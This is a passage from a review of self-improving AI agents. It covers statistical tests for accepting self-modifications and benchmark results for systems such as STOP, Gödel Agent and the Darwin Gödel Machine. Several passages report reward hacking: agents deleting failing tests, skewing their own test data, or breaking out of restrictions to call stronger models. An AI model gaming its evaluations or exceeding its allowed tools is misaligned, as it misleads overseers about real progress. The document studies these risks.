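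The same thing happens if the agent tries one candidate after another on the same tasks and keeps whatever scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes the ones that happen to work. In one experiment, small language models solved school mathematics problems while another model suggested edits to their prompts, and each edit was kept or rejected based on its score on 40 problems. No large improvement was available, yet keeping every edit that raised the score led to 13 to 21 accepted edits per run. On 120 new problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits had not helped. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse than it began.

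Wu and colleagues therefore separate choosing a candidate from confirming it:

1. The agent proposes candidates and picks one, using its development tasks however it likes.
2. It freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It sets aside a share of its error budget for this test.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks and switches only if the candidate passes.
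5. It counts that share as spent even if the candidate fails, and goes on from whichever version is now in place.

The fresh tasks were not used to choose the winner, so the luck that helped it score 69 doesn't carry over to them, and it would average 60 on them.

### The error budget

Let δ be the total probability of error that the designers will tolerate, and α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on the shares they give to successive tests. Then

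P(ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

Each test passes a useless or harmful candidate with a probability of at most its own α. The chance that at least one test makes this mistake is therefore no more than the sum of the αs, which is at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent, so the agent can use everything it has learned so far when it proposes the next candidate. With δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the agent's true average score never falls, however long it runs.

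If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the shares have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. One choice is to give test number k a share of 6δ/(π²k²). These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6.

The theorem doesn't promise any progress. An agent that rejects every change satisfies it perfectly.

### How many tasks a test needs

On each task, the paired difference is 1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of such bounded numbers is likely to stray from its true value. For n tasks fixed in advance, it gives

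true gain ≥ observed gain − √(2 ln(1/α) / n)

with a probability of error of at most α. The candidate passes if the right side is above zero, which requires n to exceed 2 ln(1/α) / gain². For an observed gain of 2 points (0.02) and an α of 5%, that is 2 × 3.00 / 0.0004, or about 15,000 tasks. A gain of 20 points needs only about 150, because a gain ten times as large needs a hundredth of the tasks.

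Even 15,000 tasks are too few for a candidate to pass reliably. If the true gain is 2 points, the observed gain will be lower about half the time, and the candidate will then fail. A formula from Wu and colleagues gives a number of tasks that guarantees a 95% chance of passing, and that number is about four times as large. The table uses a total budget of 5%.

| Test | Allowed error | Tasks if the observed gain is 2 points | Tasks for a 95% chance of confirming a true gain of 2 points |
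|---|---|---|---|
| A single test with the whole budget | 5% | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 1st in an unlimited series | 3% | 17,500 | 65,000 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 40,500 | 105,000 |
| 80th | 0.0005% | 61,000 | 137,000 |

Under the error budget, the 80th test has an allowed error about 10,000 times smaller than a single test's, but it needs only about four times as many tasks, because the number of tasks grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The small size of the gain being tested adds far more. Even on the more optimistic figures, 80 such tests with fresh tasks each time would use about 4 million tasks.

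Recent experiments on acceptance rules for self-improving agents have used between 40 and 200 tasks. With 200 tasks and the whole 5% error allowance assigned to one test, a rule based on Hoeffding's bound accepts a change only if the observed gain is above 17 percentage points. If the allowance is divided among a series of tests, the 80th test requires a gain above 35 points.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative here because it allows for the two versions disagreeing on every task. Suppose they disagree on only 10%, with the new version winning on 6% and the old one on 4%. The coin-toss test from the file-search example ignores ties, so it would need roughly 800 tasks to confirm an observed gain of 2 points. It would need just under 3,000 to have a 95% chance of confirming a true gain of that size. Both numbers are far smaller than 15,000 or 60,000, but still far larger than 200.

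An agent can also run fewer tasks by stopping as soon as the result is clear. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, because each repeated check is another chance to pass by luck. PACE uses a test based on betting instead. The agent starts with 1 unit of play money and bets half of its current total on the new version at every task where the two versions' results differ, so each win multiplies the total by 1.5 and each loss halves it. The agent accepts the change if the total reaches 20 units. If the new version is no better, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20. Eight straight wins are enough. The file-search tool's 14 wins and 4 losses leave 18.2 units, so it passes only if the total reached 20 earlier. The 5% limit on wrongly accepting a change applies to each candidate separately, and PACE sets no limit for the whole run.

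### What the tests let through

Wu and colleagues first tried the Statistical Gödel Machine on a program that computes areas under curves and can change how finely it divides them. They compared it with a rule that kept any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, that rule accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. The Statistical Gödel Machine never did, and it finished with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each candidate, with no shared error budget, also made no such mistakes and used fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

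In simulations where the researchers set the true effect of every change, the budget cut the share of runs with any error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, which do little damage. When the largest available gain was 10 points, the agent with the budget accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the agent without it.

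Their one real learning run trained an image classifier. In each round, the system continued training three copies with different step sizes, picked the one that did best on development images, and tested it on 25,000 draws from a separate pool. The first winner gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 in the test, so the system adopted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development images but lost 0.02 in the test, with 401 wins and 405 losses, so the system kept its parent. Selection bias could explain why the gain disappeared on fresh data, but one case can't establish the cause. The certificate covers only the adopted network. Certifying the smaller step size as a training method would require comparing many fresh training runs.

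The revised paper no longer counts some of the original learning results as certified improvements. One of these results was an average gain of 2.35 points over 25 training runs, but one of the reported lower bounds on the true gain was about −80 points.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared acceptance rules on agents that edited their own scaffolds for 30 rounds. They used two language models and three benchmarks, with 200 validation examples for each benchmark. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

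| Acceptance rule | What it limits | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that weren't improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | Nothing | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | The chance of accepting each bad candidate | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding version | The chance of ever accepting a bad change | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | The expected share of bad changes among those accepted | 24.8 | 2.8% |

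The Hoeffding version accepted three changes across all its runs, and another version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none, as the arithmetic predicts for 200 examples. More surprisingly, the rule with no statistical protection finished only about a point behind the best rule, even though nearly half of the changes it accepted were not improvements. Most of those changes must have done little harm, or later changes made up for the loss. But the unprotected rule was less steady, and with one model on the programming benchmark, its score fell by an average of 8.5 points from an earlier peak.

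TRUST, the rule that Gao and colleagues propose, has a weaker guarantee, which limits only the share of accepted changes that are bad. It can therefore loosen its test after each change it accepts, because one mistake among ten accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two. In these runs the designers allowed 30% of accepted changes to be bad and counted a change as bad only if it lost at least 10 points, so a series of 9-point losses would still satisfy the theorem. The agents did far better than that. The theorem also depends on how much reusing the same 200 examples inflates later candidates' scores, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the exact amount.

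A shortage of tasks also causes good changes to fail validation. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, generated 288 candidate changes to a programming agent and tested them on 48 tasks in each of four settings. By their estimates from separate tasks, about a third of the candidates met the target for improvement, but only two passed validation. Rerunning one rejected candidate gave good evidence that it gained at least 5.6 points on those separate tasks. They also prove that, in the worst case, confirming an improvement takes more runs as the agent nears a perfect score, with the number growing at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap.

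An agent with a lifetime error budget may eventually stop changing. If each test uses at most N wins and losses, any particular sequence of results is at most 2^N times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. The chance of accepting even an excellent candidate in test k is therefore at most 2^N × α_k. These chances have a finite sum, so the agent will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, even if it never runs out of good ones. Wu and colleagues note that for realistic N the bound is far too large to predict when the changes will stop. An agent that can collect more evidence for later tests may avoid stopping.

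### Can the agent still learn from its data?

These tests check whether one candidate beats the current version. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask whether an agent that keeps changing how it learns can still rely on what its data seem to show. They sort self-modifications into five kinds by their effect on the set of models the agent could end up with.

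| Kind of change | What the agent alters | Effect on the set of reachable models |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Its learning rule, such as the step size | Changes how the agent searches the set, but not the set |
| Representational | Which patterns its models can express | Can enlarge it |
| Architectural | How its parts connect, such as the depth of a network | Can enlarge it, through what the new structure can express |
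| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | Usually none, but too little memory can make learning impossible |
| Metacognitive | How it decides which changes to try and keep | Can restrict it |

The set's relevant size is its capacity, which Wang and colleagues measure by VC dimension, the largest number of points that the models can label "yes" or "no" in every possible way. For example, each model might label points on a number line "yes" wherever some polynomial is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line and changes sign at most once, so these models can label any two points in all four ways, but can't label three points yes, no, yes from left to right. Polynomials of degree 2 can label any three points in every way, and those of degree d can do the same for any d + 1 points.

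Suppose the agent raises the degree whenever that improves the fit to its data. With 50 examples, a polynomial of degree 49 can fit any labels, even ones from coin tosses, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence that the model has learned anything, even though each step looked like an improvement. Wang and colleagues see the same pattern in a coding agent that keeps adding templates, planners and checkers until it passes the tests it has access to.

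Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that the set of all models the agent can reach is learnable if and only if its capacity is finite. A set of models is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a model almost as good as the best in the set, whatever distribution the examples come from. With a finite capacity K and m examples, every model's score on the data is simultaneously within about √(K/m) of its true score, so the agent can safely choose by score. If the capacity is infinite, then for any amount of data there is a much larger set of points that the models can label in every possible way, so the labels the agent has seen may give no information about the rest.

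The capacity limit has to apply to all reachable models together. A set containing one model has capacity 0, but an agent that can move from any single model to any other can reach every model.

To keep the capacity finite, they propose a two-gate rule. The agent accepts a change only if it passes both gates:

- **Validation:** the error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which validation error can differ from true error, and τ is an extra margin.
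- **Capacity:** every model the changed agent could choose belongs to a set, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

The validation gate works because

true error of new ≤ validation error of new + ε ≤ validation error of old − ε − τ ≤ true error of old − τ

Each accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least τ. If the agent starts with an error of 40%, the best model in the set has 10%, and τ is 1 point, it can accept at most 30 changes. Unlike a Statistical Gödel Machine, the agent can use the same validation data for every decision, because ε holds for all the models in the set at once, but it needs a lot of data. If the unspecified constant in the bound is 1, a capacity of 100 and an ε of 1 point require about a million validation examples, and only improvements of more than 2 points can pass.

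The theorem shows that an agent without the capacity limit loses a worst-case guarantee, but the agent may still learn well, as large neural networks often do when such bounds would predict failure. The proof that an agent will keep increasing its capacity forever assumes a utility function that rewards capacity itself. A real agent also has limited storage. If its language model is frozen and its answers don't vary, a scaffold of at most one megabyte can't give it a capacity above about 8 million, the number of bits in the file. That limit is too high to provide a useful guarantee if the agent has only 200 examples. Designers would need a much tighter estimate of capacity, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to compute one for an agent that changes several parts at once.

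### Assumptions about the data and the score

As with the file-search test, both guarantees hold only while future tasks resemble the sampled ones. Cai and colleagues can allow for a shift in the tasks by lowering the guaranteed gain, but someone has to know how large the shift is.

The statistical tests also rely on the score being a good measure of performance. If a coding agent can raise its score by deleting the tests its code fails, a large enough sample will show with high confidence that the score rose, even though the code is no better. Both results also require that the agent can't weaken the statistical test used to evaluate it.

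The agent may also influence the data used to test it. Suppose it chooses which bug reports to work on, and those reports become its next test set. A change that makes it choose easier bugs will then look like an improvement in repairing them. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that the usual guarantees may still hold in such a loop, but nobody has proved that they do. Sengupta's agent design includes a version of the Statistical Gödel Machine's test with a correction for this influence, but Sengupta left it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

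## How do language-model agents rewrite their own code, and how much do they gain?

Most language-model agents that rewrite their own code test each new version on benchmark tasks and judge it by its score, without any statistical guarantee. In an early example, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that improves other programs and applied it to itself.

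### A program that improves programs

STOP's starting program, the improver, takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it. It asks a language model for several better versions, scores each of them and returns the best. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself as long as something can score it. Zelikman and colleagues scored an improver by the average score of the programs it produced. Each round is then

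I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

where I_t is the improver after t rounds, û is the average score and L is the language model. The old improver appears twice because it does the rewriting and is also the text to rewrite.

In the main experiment, the programs had to learn a hidden rule about strings of ten bits. Each string's label depends on whether an odd number of certain positions hold a 1, but some of the labels are wrong. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on new examples rose over one to three rounds. A single run can still get worse, partly because an improver that writes better solutions to a task isn't necessarily better at rewriting improvers.

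The improvers that GPT-4 wrote used known search strategies, such as keeping the few best versions and developing each further. One improver did better than the original on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. On 3-SAT puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, the programs it produced scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for those produced by the original improver. On a problem about where to place facilities, the scores were 22.1% and 20.6% respectively.

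Weaker models mostly made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more, and the average score fell. One strategy it generated was to replace bits of text at random, with a small probability for each line. This often left a short solution intact but broke the longer improver. In other runs most new improvers did harm, so the best-scoring one returned its input unchanged, which ended all progress. Mixtral, an open-weight model, mostly made small, harmless edits, such as better documentation, and its scores declined more slowly. STOP never changes the language model, so it depends on how well that model can already program.

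### Agents that edit all of their own code

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can read its own functions in the computer's memory and overwrite them while it is running. The agent can test itself on practice questions, rewrite any of its code and call itself again, so the new code determines what happens next. During a run, the agent decides whether to keep or undo a change.

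The agent started from a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-3.5 answering the test questions, its score on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, rose from 28.0% to 64.2%. Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed meta agent designs the other agents, reached 53.4% on MGSM. The two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other on three other benchmarks, so the freedom to rewrite everything clearly helped on only one of the four.

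In another experiment, Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions, and the MGSM score rose to 90.6%, mainly because the agent began calling stronger models. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, the agent failed six times to improve its approach. It then replaced the language model with an ordinary search program and solved every puzzle. These are sensible ways to raise a score, but they don't make the agent better at reasoning with its original model.

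Yin and colleagues also ran the process 100 times on MGSM. The score dropped temporarily in 92% of the runs, and 14% ended below the starting score. Another 4% stopped unexpectedly, usually because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, moved to real software work with SWE-bench, in which an agent tries to fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project and the project's tests check the fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of tasks that people have checked and found solvable. At each iteration, the best version so far looks through an archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and edits the agent's code. The benchmark score counts for half of a version's ranking, and cost and speed for a quarter each.

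The agent ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, its score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. At first it could only overwrite whole files, so it wrote itself tools for changing part of a file. Later it wrote a tool that finds where a Python program defines a given name.

The scores fluctuated widely. The agent reached 47% at iteration 9, fell to 27% at iteration 13, and scored 53% and 51% in the last two iterations. The 53% is the highest of 16 scores on the same 50 tasks, so it is probably a little too high as an estimate of the agent's ability, but luck can't explain a rise from 17% to around 50%. The agent had only five minutes per task, so some of the gain may come from working faster.

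The agent gained little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which the agent could consult, scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science by itself, while the agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps the agent added interrupted the model's own reasoning.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a new version

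The Self-Improving Coding Agent always builds on its best version. The Darwin Gödel Machine can build on any version that still works. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive of earlier versions.
2. Find a weakness in the parent from the record of a task it failed.
3. Have the parent add one feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new version on benchmark tasks.
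5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A version's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

Suppose version A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while version B solves 40% and has none. A's weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10 and B's is 0.27, so B is almost three times as likely to be the next parent. A version that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.05, so the machine will occasionally choose it as a parent.

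A separate model, OpenAI's o1, looks for the weakness. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the parent's attempted repair, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It then proposes one improvement as a feature request, which the parent implements. Its instructions include human advice, such as keeping tools general and avoiding loops that might never end. A request could reveal the contents of the hidden tests and let the agent hard-code the answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

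Testing is staged to save money, since running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. Each new version first gets 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets another 50. A version that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and is among the two best in the archive gets 140 more, for a total of 200.

The acceptance rule is very weak. A new version doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive, and its score only affects how often the machine builds on it. An edit could therefore survive even if it was useful only for a later repair, like the one that improved an agent's logs. Even so, only 51.3% of the new versions in the SWE-bench run could still edit code.

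### What it changed and what it gained

The best version on SWE-bench is six edits away from the starting agent, which could only view or overwrite whole files. One edit lets the agent view a chosen range of lines. Another replaces the overwriting command with one that swaps one passage of text, and makes no change if that passage appears more than once. A later edit makes the agent write up to three solutions to a task, run the project's tests on each and submit the best. This last edit improves accuracy by using more computing time on every task. Higher-scoring versions generally cost more to run, although some expensive versions did worse than cheaper ones.

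The language models' weights stayed the same. The agent also couldn't change the archive, the formula for choosing parents, the step that writes feature requests or the benchmark.

On SWE-bench Verified, 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in languages such as C++, Java, Python and Rust. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the self-modifications and the cheaper o3-mini did the exercises. The score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

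On the 50 Polyglot exercises that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The starting agent did about equally well on these 50 and on the full set, so they weren't easier for it. The best version scored 7 points higher on these 50 than on the full set, probably because of luck and edits that happened to suit those exercises.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

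| Method | SWE-bench Verified | 50 Polyglot exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Each edit builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Each edit builds on the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the agent hardly improved, because one bad edit made all the later ones harder. Two ancestors of the best version, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only higher-scoring versions would have discarded them.

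The row where the starting agent writes every edit is the most informative about self-improvement. The edited versions never edit anything, yet the score still rises by 19 of the 30 points. Most of the gain on SWE-bench therefore came from searching through many designs, which a fixed editor can also do. In this comparison, the editor's own improvement accounts for at most the remaining 11 points. Even 11 may be too high, because the run with the fixed editor cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full one. But its progress had already slowed, so more money might not have helped much. On Polyglot, the full method averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its 10-point lead there is probably not luck.

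### Do the changes work elsewhere?

The changes from the SWE-bench run also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the 200 tasks and the best version solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%.

The changes from the Polyglot run raised scores much less when the agent used other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 32.0% and the best version 33.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 35.6% and 36.8%. Each gain is about three exercises out of 225. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, though Zhang and colleagues take them as evidence that the improvements carry over between models.

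The version evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the version evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot version scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. The SWE-bench run may have produced more useful tools because its tasks involve finding and changing code across many files, while a Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing one file from scratch.

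In another run, Zhang and colleagues gave the machine only Python exercises. Its best version still did far better than the starting agent in languages such as C++ and Rust, and nearly as well as a version developed on exercises in all the languages.

### A weak start

Zhang and colleagues made the starting agent simple to leave room for visible improvement. People had already built much better agents around the same model. OpenHands, for example, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one point more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best version. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own summary, suggests that such systems could soon outperform agents designed by hand. On Polyglot, the best version beat Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had tested it on that benchmark for over a year. On SWE-bench, the experiment shows that a program can find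 roughly what skilled engineers had found, without anyone telling it which tools to build.

The 200 tasks are also less varied than the benchmark's name suggests. They come from only three Python projects, and about three-quarters come from one, the web framework Django.

Switching to a better model can raise an agent's score as much as weeks of self-modification. The unmodified starting agent scored 32.0% on Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than the 30.7% that the best modified version reached with o3-mini. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that the best agents passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025. By 2026, an agent that had not modified itself could score 68.3% on 60 of the benchmark's tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model.

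The scaffold still matters with better models. In the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved slightly fewer tasks than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19.0% against 20.0%). In the improved scaffold, it solved three times as many. A strong model may need good tools to perform well, and self-modification is one way to get them.

### Learning from more than one failure

Each edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine responds to a single failed task. If the agent failed because of something peculiar to that task, the edit may be of no use anywhere else. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed what the agent sees before it writes an edit. Their system still makes some edits from a single failure, but it adds two kinds of comparison:

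- **Reaction-norm mutation** shows the agent its own records from two different tasks and asks for a weakness or pattern that they share.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** shows the agent how a version from another branch of the archive handled the same task. If the other version succeeded, the agent tries to work out what made the difference and adapts the idea to its own code.

Both use records that the search has already produced. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the agent, any of which could be at fault. If a second failed task depends on only two of those ten, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in one of those two parts. Liu and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of an agent, that such comparisons make an edit more likely to repair a faulty part. The argument does not hold if the two tasks failed for unrelated reasons.

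The Mendel Gödel Machine scored higher on two coding benchmarks than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do. Both systems started from the same agent, used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and made 24 self-modifications. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the starting agent solved 41, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent 44 and the Mendel Gödel Machine's best agent 47. On a subset of 60 Polyglot exercises, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent 93.2%.

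The Polyglot gain is large, but the lead of three tasks on SWE-bench could be chance. The same experiments show how much these scores can vary. Without cross-lineage hybridization, the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the computing time required limited how many times they could repeat the runs. The SWE-bench run alone took 96 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

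The evolved agents also did better on work they hadn't practised. The Polyglot agent raised the score on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent lowered it to 13.3%. With the larger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 75.0%, against 45.0% for the starting agent. Part of that 30-point gain may come from fixing a poor match between the starting agent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the starting agent had scored 68.3% with the much smaller Qwen model.

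### Scoring edits before running them

Testing is the expensive part of all these methods. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, try to predict which edits are worth testing. They turn the text of an edit into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its content, reduce the list to eight numbers, e₁ to e₈, and combine these with the parent's score:

predicted score = b + w₀ × parent's score + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₈e₈

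The constants b and w₀ to w₈ come from fitting the formula to the results of 96 edits tested before the search. At each of the search's 24 steps, the model proposes eight edits, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

The formula's predictions are weak. Their correlation with the edits' measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34, where a perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 and a random one about 0. Fitting the formula also takes about two-thirds or more of the whole testing budget. For the same number of test runs, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method can test 144 edits on Polyglot instead of 24, without predicting anything.

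Darzi and colleagues repeated each experiment 12 times and measured the results on exercises that the search had not used. HumanEval+ in the table is a set of short Python programming problems.

| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel method | Edits scored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
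| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Scoring edits first did slightly better every time. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95% interval for its lead runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the true difference may be zero. The gains over the starting agent, between 4 and 8 points, are more certain. They are far smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 30 points, perhaps because the starting agent here was already reasonable for such short exercises. It wrote a solution, ran the unit tests and tried once more if they failed.

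### Editing during a task

An agent might also change itself in the middle of a task, as *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes. For example, an agent that keeps failing to find what it needs in a huge log file might write a small program to pick out the relevant lines, and use it straight away. The agent avoids a long and costly search for a better version of itself beforehand, and the tool can fit the problem exactly. But it can't first compare two versions of itself on a benchmark, so it has to judge from the current task whether the tool helps.

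This counts as self-improvement only if the agent keeps the tool for later tasks, a condition that *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) also sets.

### Which scores can one compare?

The percentages from these experiments look alike, but the models and tasks behind them differ.

| System | Model doing the tasks | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% |
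| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 from SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | All 225 Polyglot exercises | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Edits scored first | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 145 from Polyglot, held out | 57.4% | 65.2% |

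The Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 50.0%, but the Mendel Gödel Machine started with an agent that already scored 68.3%, so the final scores don't show which method is better. Their gains of 10 and 30 points aren't comparable either, because a weak agent has more easy improvements left to find. The Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine used nearly the same model, but different tasks and time limits. The closest to a direct comparison of these two methods comes from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always builds on its best agent, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does. That version scored 39.7%, about 10 points less than the one that can build on any agent.

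A score alone does not show how much self-modification contributed. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified for another system, Group-Evolving Agents. Measuring that system's gain would also require the score of its starting agent with the same model on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues report that their evolved agent beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on Polyglot with a model they estimate to be about 117 times smaller. But GPT-5's score comes from a public leaderboard, where it ran in a different scaffold that nobody had evolved for it in the same way.

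## Do these agents get better at improving themselves?

An agent that solves more tasks after rewriting its own code may be no better at rewriting code than before. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gained 30 percentage points in its run on SWE-bench, but an agent that never changed could have made the rewrites behind 19 of them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a coding agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because modifying the agent is a coding task. But self-improvement also requires the agent to examine its own failures, guess their cause and choose a change that will help on other tasks, and a benchmark of bug reports tests little of this. The link is weaker still outside coding. *Hyperagents* gives the example of a poetry-writing agent, which could write better poems without getting better at editing its own code.

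### What would count as evidence?

The speed at which an agent's scores rise isn't enough to tell whether it is getting better at improving itself, because improvements can also get harder to find. Suppose each round makes the agent 10% better at finding improvements, but each improvement is 20% harder to find than the last. The gain then shrinks by about 8% each round.

A fair test starts the old and new improvers from the same agent. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that they need the same information, tasks, evaluator and range of permitted changes. Researchers then measure each improver's gain on tasks kept out of the search, relative to the test runs, model calls and computing time it used. Another run keeps the improver fixed while the search continues, to show how much of the gain comes from searching longer.

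An agent can produce large gains without showing that it gets better at improving itself. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, gave six AI research agents $500 of computing services per benchmark to improve a language model and its scaffold. The best, Anthropic's Opus 5, raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 17.7% to 50.3%. But it was improving a system other than itself, and Meng and colleagues have not yet tested whether the improved systems would do better research.

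### Judging a version by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked whether an agent's own score predicts how good its descendants will be. After each search, they compared every version's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's searches, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent's measure, it was 0.44 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.27 on Polyglot. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a version is worth building on.

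The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a version by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Ideally it would know the clade's metaproductivity, which is the expected score of the best agent the clade will contain when the search ends. Since nobody can know this in advance, the machine estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated value of a version = tasks its clade has passed / tasks its clade has attempted

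Suppose version A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its children pass 36 of 120, while version B passes 24 of 60 and its children pass 66 of 120. A itself scores higher than B, 50% against 40%. But B's clade, meaning B and its children, has passed 50% of its tasks and A's only 37%, so the machine is more likely to build on B. The choice is partly random, especially early in the search and for clades with few tests.

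The machine also chooses at each step between creating a new version and testing an existing one on one more task, so it can stop testing a version that keeps failing. It creates a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 versions.

All three methods in the table started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests.

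| Method | 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Repeated errors after 360 tests | 25.4% | 572 |
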